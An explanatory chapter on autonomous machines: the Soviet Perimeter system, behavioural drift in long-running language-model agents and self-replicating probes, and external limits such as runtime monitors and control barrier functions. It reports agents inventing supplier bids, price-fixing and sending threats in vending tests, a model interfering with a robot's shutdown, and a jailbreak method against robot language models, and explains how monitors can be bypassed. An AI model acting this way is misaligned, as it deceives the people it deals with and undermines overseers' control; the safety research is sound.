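The Soviet Union built a nuclear system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order to retaliate. The system included command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. After launch, they would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The Soviet military tested the rockets from 1979, held a major test of the system in November 1984 and put it into service in 1985.

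Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, and from the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on interviews with him and other insiders. In their account, the leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and contact with the General Staff had to be lost. Even if both happened, a small crew in a deep bunker would still have to launch the command rockets.

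Other insiders disagreed about whether the system needed that crew. The American analyst John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet officials in the early 1990s. One retired general described a system that could launch the missiles automatically, even if no commander survived. A senior missile engineer said that he had worked on such a design but that the military leadership had rejected it. Hoffman also concludes that the planners considered a fully automatic version and turned it down. This account is better supported, but it rests mostly on the memories of a few people, and the documents that could settle the question remain secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but outsiders don't know how its present version works.

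The base-rate problem from the section on recognising threats explains why the designers wanted more than silence. Suppose that the link to the General Staff fails 20 times a year for ordinary reasons, and that a nuclear attack comes once in 50 years. An attack then causes only about one in 1,000 of the silences. Now add blast sensors that detect 90% of attacks and give a false alarm during one ordinary link failure in 10,000. When silence and a sensor alarm coincide, the chance of a real attack rises to

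$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.0001\times 20}=\frac{0.018}{0.020}=90\%$$

This is a large improvement, but one alarm in ten would still be false, and a mistaken retaliation would start a nuclear war. The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently of the link. A large earthquake could shake the ground and cut the cables at the same time, just as the fire in San Francisco both darkened the traffic lights and disrupted the phone network. Prior activation and a human crew are meant to catch such cases, but the crew would be cut off from its superiors and have little information beyond the readings that raised the alarm.

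Yarynich defended the system as a safeguard against haste. A leader who received an uncertain warning of incoming missiles had only minutes to decide whether to fire. With Perimeter activated, he could wait, because retaliation would still follow if the warning was true and he was killed, and nothing would happen if it was false. This is a serious argument, since false warnings did occur during the Cold War, and it applies even if the system is secret. Perimeter was less useful as a deterrent, because the Soviet Union kept it secret from the United States.

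## Whether behaviour changes over a long mission

By 2011, Perimeter had gone 26 years without doing the one thing its designers built it to do. A machine that works alone for that long may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it. Drift is a gradual change in a machine's behaviour during operation, away from what its makers tested or intended.

A machine's behaviour can drift in three ways. It may go on learning, which changes its rules for choosing actions. It may collect memories and notes that affect its choices even though its program stays the same. Or its program may develop errors, either in storage or when the machine copies it.

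### Which machines can change

Many weapons and spacecraft run fixed software, so learning can't change their behaviour. A close-in gun, for example, compares every missile with the same target profile. But a fixed program can still behave differently over time if it keeps a record of past events. The NEAR spacecraft stopped interrupting long thruster firings after the fifth switch between its computers, even though its rules never changed.

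| Machine | Learning during operation | Memories and notes | Errors in storage or copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun or sentry with a fixed profile | No | Little beyond the current tracks | Possible in storage |
| Spacecraft | Usually not | Counters, settings, stored commands | Possible, since radiation can flip bits |
| Driverless car | Usually only at the company, between software releases | Maps and trip data | Possible in storage |
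| Language-model agent | Usually not during a run | Often a great deal | Possible in storage |
| Self-replicating probe (hypothetical) | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Possible with every copy |

If a machine learns in the field, a test covers only what it had learned when it was tested. A test at the end of the first training phase would have shown the players in Perolat and colleagues' orchard to be peaceful, but they later learned to attack one another.

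Small changes can also add up unnoticed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation of a self-modifying agent complies with safety rules 1% less than the one before, compliance falls by about 40% in 50 generations. The 1% is an assumption chosen for illustration. The paper also argues that compliance would tend to fall rather than rise, because safety rules reduce performance and a process that selects for performance weakens them unless its score includes safety.

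Developers miss the loss only if they compare each generation with the one before it. If they compare each generation with the original and set an alarm at a 5% loss, the alarm goes off at the sixth generation. Comparing with the original works less well if the decline is sudden, and the same paper cites research in which safety seemed to hold until it collapsed at a threshold.

### What accumulated notes do

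A language model usually stays fixed while an agent runs, but the text that the agent reads at each step keeps growing. Many agents also save lessons from past tasks and look them up later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether these saved lessons alone can make an agent less safe. In one experiment, agents with records of past successes and failures sometimes acted unsafely, while the same models without memory never did. The change could be abrupt, and a specific incident could trigger it. For instance, a shop agent whose records link refunds with good ratings might suddenly start refunding everybody.

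*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents responded less safely to harmful instructions after storing experience from harmless household-robot tasks, although the underlying model had not changed. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that attacks on agents succeeded much less often after researchers removed the agents' memory. The researchers had constructed the misleading memories for the test themselves, so the result shows that bad memories do harm but not how often ordinary work produces them.

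Operators could wipe the notes regularly. But a patrol robot would then also forget which villagers cross its area every morning.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment firm

An agent may also stop pursuing its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a share portfolio with a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The agents then received news articles and emails in favour of the opposite goal, profit, but no order to change. The researchers scored drift from 0, meaning the agent kept to its goal as faithfully as in an undisturbed run, to a maximum of 1. They ran each condition 20 times, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

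When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other one.

That wording was not enough in another version, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, but in the hardest cases it kept a few shares it should have sold. Across the models, failing to sell accounted for more drift than buying did. The equivalent for a guard robot would be failing to stand down after a week on high alert.

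To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly stayed low, so the amount of text since the original instructions probably did not cause it. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own past actions, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If so, a long routine can be a hazard, because each repetition makes it harder for the agent to do something else.

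Newer models did much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in 30 steps in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue the run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A replacement robot could likewise inherit drift if it starts work by reading its predecessor's log.

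Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal in the instructions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The researchers count this as drift, but one could equally say the agents were too steady, since they kept following an order that was no longer in force. Most conditions had only ten runs per model, and the results differed in a simulated emergency room, so the ranking of the models may not hold in other settings.

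A drift score also combines different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates losing the goal from losing track of what the goal refers to. A guard robot with the first problem loses the instruction to let the doctor through. A robot with the second still has the instruction but can no longer identify which visitor is the doctor, so repeating the instruction won't help.

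Armies have no accepted way to test for any of this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing has no criterion for goal drift. One difficulty is that an agent has to adapt its intermediate goals to circumstances, and useful adaptation is hard to distinguish from drift.

### Running a vending machine for months

Unlike the investment agents, the agents in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) were not pushed towards another goal. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order goods by email, stock a simulated vending machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, and could cover more than 200 simulated days. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens but could save notes. Each model had five runs, and one person tried the task once for comparison.

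| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

On average, the best model earned far more than the person, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst. Failures usually began with a small mistake. The agent treated the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived, tried to stock the machine that morning and got an error message. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent pursued some imaginary cause and rarely recovered.

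In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to go on. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It sent demands every day and shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. O3-mini stopped using its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages describing actions it never carried out. Only Haiku's threats come close to aggression, and it would have had no reason to make them if it had checked its stock again.

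Running out of memory does not fully explain the agents' failures. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes the pattern as high variance between runs rather than smooth decay.

A short trial can miss failures that are likely over a long mission, even if the daily risk stays constant. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance each day of going off course, and never recovers. Its chance of failing is 14% within a month but 84% within a year, so most such agents would pass a one-month trial and then fail a one-year mission. If a weekly reset put each failed agent back on course, the agent would be off course less than 2% of the time. That may be good enough for a shop, but a guard robot can do a lot of harm in the half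 week that an average failure would last before the reset.

### The 2026 models

Newer models keep a shop going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the test, which lasts a full simulated year and adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, in a test with competing machines. The test's makers estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. These figures don't show how often the newer agents still stray from the task, because an average can hide a failed run.

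A simple program may be both steadier and better at the job than a language-model agent. In *AutoVend* (2026), a test published in October, agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock.

The main concern about the strongest agents is now how they make their money. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same contest, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This behaviour looks more like the result of a badly chosen objective than of drift. Agents in this test have had instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise their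 bank balance, and cheating a simulated customer raises it.

Replacing the model can suddenly change an agent's conduct. Andon Labs, which runs the Vending-Bench test, found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, though that model earned less than its predecessors and still took part in some price-fixing (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back towards the deceptive conduct of earlier ones. An operator who installs an update during a mission therefore has to test the agent again.

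### Agents that rewrote their own instructions

The vending agents could add notes but not change their instructions. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction and ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a file called SOUL that described who it was, and the system loaded this file at the start of each session. The agent could edit the file, so what it wrote in one session helped determine how it acted in the next.

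The agents also had to stay within a budget, and running out of money counted as death. Early on, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily allowance on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers fixed this waste by lengthening the interval. After that, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a message to its successor, beginning "To the next self who wakes up: good morning."

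The largest change in behaviour followed another human decision. The original software included a clause stating that each agent had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April, the researchers deleted this clause and an instruction to stay silent when idle, and told the agents that they were artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous behaviour from behaviour caused by the new wording.

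In early April, what the agents wrote on their own was barely distinguishable in a statistical comparison, but by mid-May it was clearly distinct. They stayed much alike in conversation with one another. The agents ran on four families of models, which may have contributed to the differences, and the researchers kept adding tools throughout.

None of the agents could support itself. Each started with $600, and when the money ran low the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned on its own was $5, from a book of sami's essays. One agent took an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The researchers saw no agent pursue harmful escalation, seize resources or try to escape its restrictions. That is mildly reassuring, but humans watched the agents, controlled their money and could switch any of them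 off, and twelve weeks is short compared with a space mission.

### Space probes that copy themselves

Errors in copying matter most for a machine that builds its own successors. Nobody has built a space probe that does this, but astronomers have argued about the idea for decades because of Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. In 1980, Frank Tipler argued that a single probe that copied itself at every star it visited could fill the Milky Way with copies in much less time than the Earth has existed. Since no probes seem to be here, he concluded that no other civilisations exist in the galaxy.

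Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because copying errors might produce a version that multiplied without limit. In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some damaged copies might turn into predators and dismantle other probes for parts. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how a large enough copying error might leave a probe unable to recognise its parent as one of its own kind, so that it treats the parent as raw material without any hostility.

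Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated the result for 500 stars. He used equations that biologists apply to foxes and rabbits. At a single star, leaving out travel between stars, they are

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=b_R R\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right)-d_R R P \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=b_P P R-d_P P$$

*R* is the number of prey probes and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands. The prey multiply at rate *b<sub>R</sub>* until they approach *K*, the most the star's resources can support, and predators destroy them at a rate set by *d<sub>R</sub>*. Predators multiply by consuming prey (*b<sub>P</sub>*) and break down at rate *d<sub>P</sub>*.

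The populations stop changing when *R* equals *d<sub>P</sub>*/*b<sub>P</sub>*. With Forgan's standard values, that leaves 1,000 prey and about 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey. Predators therefore remove 95% of the prey but don't wipe them out, because predators starve when prey become scarce. Forgan concludes that too many probes would survive for predators to explain why we see none. The 2022 paper criticises some of his assumptions but also concludes that predators can't resolve the paradox.

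Both models start with predators already present, so they can't show how likely a copying error is to create one. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, doubts that it would happen at all. He points out that Tipler had already answered the objection by arguing that engineers can build in a check that stops any altered copy from working. He adds that a mission to every star requires about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a cancer usually dies with its host, while a runaway probe could go on copying itself at the next star.

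### How well a check protects the copies

Without a check, even rare errors accumulate. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed change, the share of lineages with at least one change after 1,000 generations is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

If one in every 1,000 copies of a self-replicating probe introduces a change, the chance that a probe carries at least one change is about 10% after 100 generations and more than 99% after 5,000. If probes travel ten light years between copies, 1,000 generations cover at most a tenth of the Milky Way's width. Most changes would do nothing or stop the probe from working. But 100 billion copies would include about 100 million new changes, and a change that made a probe copy itself faster would spread.

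A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from an entire file. The parent probe calculates it for the original program and for the copy, and destroys the copy if the numbers differ. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of going unnoticed, or 10<sup>−77</sup>. Even if all 100 billion copies contained errors, the chance that any would pass is about 10<sup>−66</sup>. The check itself is more likely to fail, because a damaged probe running damaged checking software might accept anything. The parent or another probe therefore has to do the checking.

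The same method protects a program stored in a border gun or a spacecraft, where errors are already rare. But a checksum shows only whether the program has changed. NEAR's faulty abort script would have passed the check because the command was missing from the original, and every exact copy would have had the same fault.

The program can also stay the same while its surroundings change. Suppose two countries make peace and let farmers into their former border strip. A sentry gun that treats everyone there as an enemy still runs the software its engineers approved, but nearly all its targets are now harmless. Worn parts and dirty lenses can also change what the machine does without altering its program.

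Checksums are also of little use for an agent's notes, because the notes are supposed to change and a checksum would flag every new entry, whether the entry was true or false.

### Whether a machine could keep its goal indefinitely

Some researchers think machines could hold a goal far more steadily than any human institution. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do almost any task at least as well as a person, would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. They argue that AGI would also make it feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

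A comparison with human institutions makes it more plausible that a machine could keep its original goal over a long mission. A church or a state depends on people who die, and their successors reinterpret the founding documents. A machine could store its goal in several places and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 0.1% chance of damage in a year, two or more are damaged in the same year only about once in 330,000 years. The machine could also restart an exact copy of its original self and have that copy check whether the current version had strayed from the goal.

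But this is a claim about what engineers could build. The conclusion in *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel 2021) depends on stable, goal-directed AGI existing. In the Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, a writer who relies on the idea of lock-in calls his own earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". And storing a goal perfectly doesn't settle how to apply it in situations its designers never imagined.

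The opposite view is that a machine left alone for long enough will diverge from its makers' intentions, because its experience is unlike theirs and nobody corrects it. The language-model experiments support this view for agents that act on a growing record or rewrite their own instructions, but not for a gun with fixed software. Isolation alone does not alter a program, though it leaves any change uncorrected for longer. The right view for a given machine therefore depends mainly on what the machine can rewrite and whether anything compares it with the original version.

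A steady goal is an advantage only if the goal is right. A landmine's behaviour does not drift, for example, but landmines still kill farmers decades after a war has ended. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, and that an agent with a harmful goal would be more dangerous if it could pursue that goal over a long period.

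## Limits on where, when and against what a machine may act

Designers can rarely be certain that a machine has the right objective or will recognise everyone correctly, but they can set limits on its actions that apply whatever its objective is. The guard robot described earlier attacked people whenever its designers had set the penalty for harm too low. If the robot carries only a siren and can't leave its compound, a badly chosen penalty does far less damage.

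### What a limit can cap

A limit can restrict where a machine acts, how long it acts, which types of target it may attack, the number of engagements, or the force it uses in each. All of these reduce the expected harm even if the machine remains just as poor at recognising targets.

Suppose a patrol robot covers 10 square kilometres for 48 hours. In each square kilometre it meets one harmless visitor an hour, on foot or in a vehicle. It wrongly attacks 1% of them, and half of its attacks kill somebody. The expected number of deaths is

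$$D = r \times A \times T \times p \times f$$

where *r* is the number of visitors per square kilometre per hour, *A* the area, *T* the time in hours, *p* the probability of a wrongful attack and *f* the number of deaths per attack. The error probability *p* is 1% in every row of the table.

| Limit | Expected wrongful attacks | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Area: 2 square kilometres instead of 10 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
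| Duration: 6 hours instead of 48 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Target type: only vehicles, 5% of the visitors | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Engagements: one, after which the robot waits for a person | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Force: a net that kills one time in 100 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| Area and duration together | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The table assumes that visitors are spread evenly across the patrol area. If they all live in one village, shrinking the area saves them only if it removes the village. The vehicle row also assumes that an attack on a vehicle kills no more people than an attack on a walker, but an attack on a bus can kill more.

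The cap on engagements is most useful against a defect that affects every decision, as in the first section's example, where one sentry in 100 misread everybody. With a cap of one engagement, that sentry attacks once instead of 480 times, and the average across all 100 falls from 4.8 attacks per sentry to 0.01.

Limits also make a machine less useful against real attackers. An intruder who knows the boundary can wait outside it, and one who knows the robot may fire only once can send a decoy first. Designers therefore have to decide how much protection to give up for the sake of these limits.

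Some limits are physical and need no software. A small battery limits how long a machine can operate, a three-round magazine limits the number of engagements, and the end-stops that were reportedly missing at Lohatla would have limited the arc in which the gun could fire. An inspector can check these limits by looking at the machine, unlike a setting in its code.

### The Swedish drone test

In a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, a drone chose and attacked a target by itself within limits that people had set, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, and the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software. A person pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It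 then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link, though a pilot stood ready to take over.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a drone ranks targets, with an example that may come from a separate flight. A weighted formula scores the objects the camera has detected, which can differ in type, in how often the drone has seen them and in how confident the software is about them. The drone pursues the highest-scoring object. If one with a higher score comes into view, the drone can change targets without asking anyone. If the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to its last known position and looks again.

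A ranking only compares the objects on the list. If the software misclassifies a snowplough as a radar vehicle and detects no higher-ranked target, it ranks the snowplough first. A limit on area prevents an attack on the snowplough if it is outside the boundary, even when the software has misclassified it. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, so checking whether a target is inside the boundary should be technically easy, provided the drone knows its own position.

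Limiting how long a drone may act also limits the area it can reach, but only loosely. At 20 metres a second, about the speed Scaleout gives, a drone can travel at most 6.4 kilometres in 320 seconds. A circle of that radius covers 129 square kilometres, enough for a medium-sized town and its suburbs.

Public accounts don't show how tight the Swedish limits were. Tom's Hardware mentions "human-set parameters", and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) refers to a map drawn by people, but neither gives the size of the area or lists excluded objects. The result is good evidence that cheap software can find and hit a vehicle on a test range, but weak evidence that the limits would protect anyone, because a test range has no passing traffic, such as snowploughs.

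### Enforcing a limit from outside

If the program that chooses the target also enforces the limit, one fault can disable both. Engineers therefore often enforce the limit with a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks every command before it reaches the motors or the trigger. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex main program that works well but that nobody can fully verify with a backup controller simple enough to verify.

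Suppose a patrol robot moves at up to 5 metres a second and must stay inside a boundary. The monitor checks its commands every half second:

1. The main program proposes a movement.
2. The monitor calculates where the robot would be at the next check, and whether the backup could still stop it inside the boundary from there.
3. If so, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, it disconnects the main program, and the backup controller brakes.
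5. The main program gets control back only when it proposes a movement that passes the test, such as turning round.

The monitor has to intervene well before the boundary. If the brakes slow the robot by 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs 5 metres to stop from full speed. It may travel another 2.5 metres before the next check, and its position estimate may be wrong by a metre. The monitor must therefore take over when the robot is 8.5 metres from the boundary.

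To show that the robot won't cross the line, engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the brakes work. This holds even if the main program has the wrong objective, was trained on poor data or is under an enemy's control. The US Air Force uses a similar principle to protect human pilots. Since 2014 its F-16 fighters have carried a system that continually calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and pulls up if the pilot doesn't. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

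A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. The monitor on the NEAR spacecraft shut down a healthy engine because its acceleration limit was too tight. The backup action a monitor triggers must also be safe in the situation at hand, and pulling over was not safe when a woman was underneath the Cruise robotaxi. Aircraft have no backup as simple as braking is for a slow robot in a field.

The monitor also has to control the only route to the motors or the trigger. If the main program can reach the firing circuit some other way, or rewrite the monitor's memory, it can get around the limit. Even a perfect monitor can't stop a machine if the mechanism that carries out the monitor's orders has broken. At Lohatla, the break was between the selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, so an electronic order to stop turning might never have reached the barrel, though a steel block would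 still have stopped it.

### Slowing down near the boundary

The Simplex monitor lets the robot approach at full speed and then brakes hard. A control barrier function instead restricts the robot more and more as it nears the boundary. The roboticist Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern version in the 2010s. If *d* is the distance to the boundary in metres, one such rule is

$$\dot d \ge -0.5\,d$$

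The term on the left is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. The rule therefore limits the robot's approach speed, in metres per second, to 0.5 times its distance in metres. The robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, and it may not go past the boundary.

A robot that always approaches as fast as the rule allows gets closer but never arrives. Starting at 10 metres, its distance after *t* seconds is

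$$d(t)=10\,e^{-0.5t}$$

so it is 3.7 metres away after two seconds and 7 centimetres away after ten. If something pushes the robot 4 metres outside, *d* becomes −4 and the same rule requires it to return at 2 metres a second or faster.

The monitor changes the main program's command only as much as it must. If *u* is the command, it solves

$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{wanted}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot d(u)\ge -0.5\,d$$

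If a robot is heading diagonally towards a fence, this slows its movement towards the fence without changing its movement along it. The robot can keep patrolling at the edge, whereas the Simplex backup would have stopped it.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the robot is accurate. To follow the rule from 10 metres away at full speed, the robot must decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared, the most its brakes can provide in this example. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 12.5 metres to stop and slides 2.5 metres over the line. Designers can set a factor below 0.5 for such conditions, but the robot will then approach every boundary more slowly.

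### What can serve as a boundary

Both methods need a reliable position estimate. If false navigation signals shift that estimate by 500 metres, the fence shifts by the same distance, and the monitor keeps the robot inside the wrong area. Iran claimed to have misled an American drone in this way in 2011. A second position source that doesn't use satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, makes the deception harder. A buried wire that the robot can detect also works for a small compound.

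An armed robot confined to an area can still shoot outside it, because a rifle bullet can travel several kilometres. Limits on the robot therefore have to cover the direction and range of its fire as well as its position. The same barrier rule can limit direction if *d* is the angle in degrees between the barrel and a forbidden sector.

The limit must also be expressed in quantities that sensors can measure, such as distance, angle, time, speed, temperature or the number of shots. "Do not harm civilians" doesn't meet this requirement, because being a civilian is a legal status. A man with a rifle may be a shepherd, and a uniformed soldier who raises his hands to surrender is protected even if he looked like a lawful target a second earlier. Sensors can't measure how close a person is to changing from one status to the other.

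Engineers could add a civilian classifier to the monitor, but it would make mistakes like the main program's, and largely the same ones if it used the same camera. The mathematics would then guarantee only that the robot never attacks anyone classified as a civilian, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that it never attacks a civilian. The laws of war also require a decision about whether expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. This is even harder because it involves judging the purpose of the attack.

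Designers use limits that are not defined in terms of civilians, such as a stretch of open sea, a period of ten minutes or a radar signal. These limits protect civilians only if the person who chose them knew where civilians would be. If a fishing fleet enters the area five minutes after launch, it is in danger even though the machine stays within every limit.

### Limits written in words

An operator can give a language model a rule that a monitor can't use, such as not to harm civilians, and the model may apply it sensibly in cases nobody listed. But the instruction only makes a forbidden action less likely, and the written bans in *Emergence World* didn't stop several models from stealing and setting fires. If a model follows a rule in 99.9% of its decisions and makes 1,000 decisions a day, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once on any given day.

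Tests on robots show how easily someone can get a model to break such a rule. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues describe a program that rephrased forbidden requests until the robot's language model complied. They tested it on a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled robot and a robot dog, with requests that included finding the best place to set off a bomb. The program often succeeded with every request. Newer models may resist these tricks better, but some of the people who encounter a guard robot will have good reason to invent new ones.

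*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) combines written safety rules with software that enforces them. A second language model, which the attacker can't prompt, turns general safety rules and a description of the surroundings into precise restrictions, such as "never enter region 4". A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these restrictions and changes it if necessary. The guardrails reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under attack from 92% to less than 2.5%. The program applies the restrictions exactly, so much depends on the second model's translation. If that model fails to account for a child in region 4, it won't produce the restriction, and the program will let the robot enter.

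Software limits also fail if the model can edit them. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported a test in 2026 in which a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol and could see a person press the robot's shutdown button. In 3 of 10 runs with the physical robot, the model interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but whatever the rate, the remedy is a switch that cuts power to the motors, because the model can't edit such a switch.

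### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the most detailed attempt to turn the laws of war into a monitor, in work for the US Army from 2007. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the weapon and the program that proposes an attack.

The governor first converts sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is within 50 metres of a hospital". It then checks these statements against prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations to attack from the mission's orders. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the default is to hold fire. If an attack is permitted, the governor then looks for the weapon and aiming point that should do the least damage to the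 surroundings.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, a drone found a large group of enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor classified the group as a military target but blocked the drone from firing because a rule protected cemeteries.

Arkin argued that a machine might behave better than soldiers, who get frightened, angry and tired, though he didn't claim it could be perfectly ethical. A machine need not shoot first to save itself, and it can record everything it does. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. The argument is serious, and the record of mistaken identification by people in Afghanistan supports it. But a machine will have no need to protect itself only if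 its designers avoid the incentives that gave the guard robot that need.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objected that the governor relies on information no machine can reliably supply. Even with perfect rules, it would not prohibit an attack on a child with a toy gun if the sensors reported the child as a combatant. Human Rights Watch added in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that soldiers feel compassion as well as fear and anger, and that compassion sometimes stops them from shooting when the rules allow it. Others objected to calling the governor "ethical", since it only compares statements with a list.

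The cemetery example partly supports Sharkey, because a cemetery has fixed coordinates. The rule that stopped the attack was in effect a limit on area, which a much simpler monitor could have enforced. The governor is less useful where the law depends on what people intend. Arkin supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers could show that the weapons outperform soldiers. He opposed a permanent ban because it would end research that might save civilians.

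### What the American directive requires

Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits on time and area must end it or ask an operator, as described in the section on fallback behaviour. The rule sets no figures for these limits but says they must match the commander's intentions, so a commander who wants a drone to search 500 square kilometres for a day complies as fully as one who allows it a single field for ten minutes. A fixed maximum would be hard to write, because a search area that is reckless to allow in a city may be harmless at sea.

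The US Department of Defense relies mainly on review rather than numerical limits. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces receive them. At the first stage they check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the targets, the software or the intended surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. For example, a sentry gun intended for a closed border strip would need one if the army wanted to use it where farmers work.

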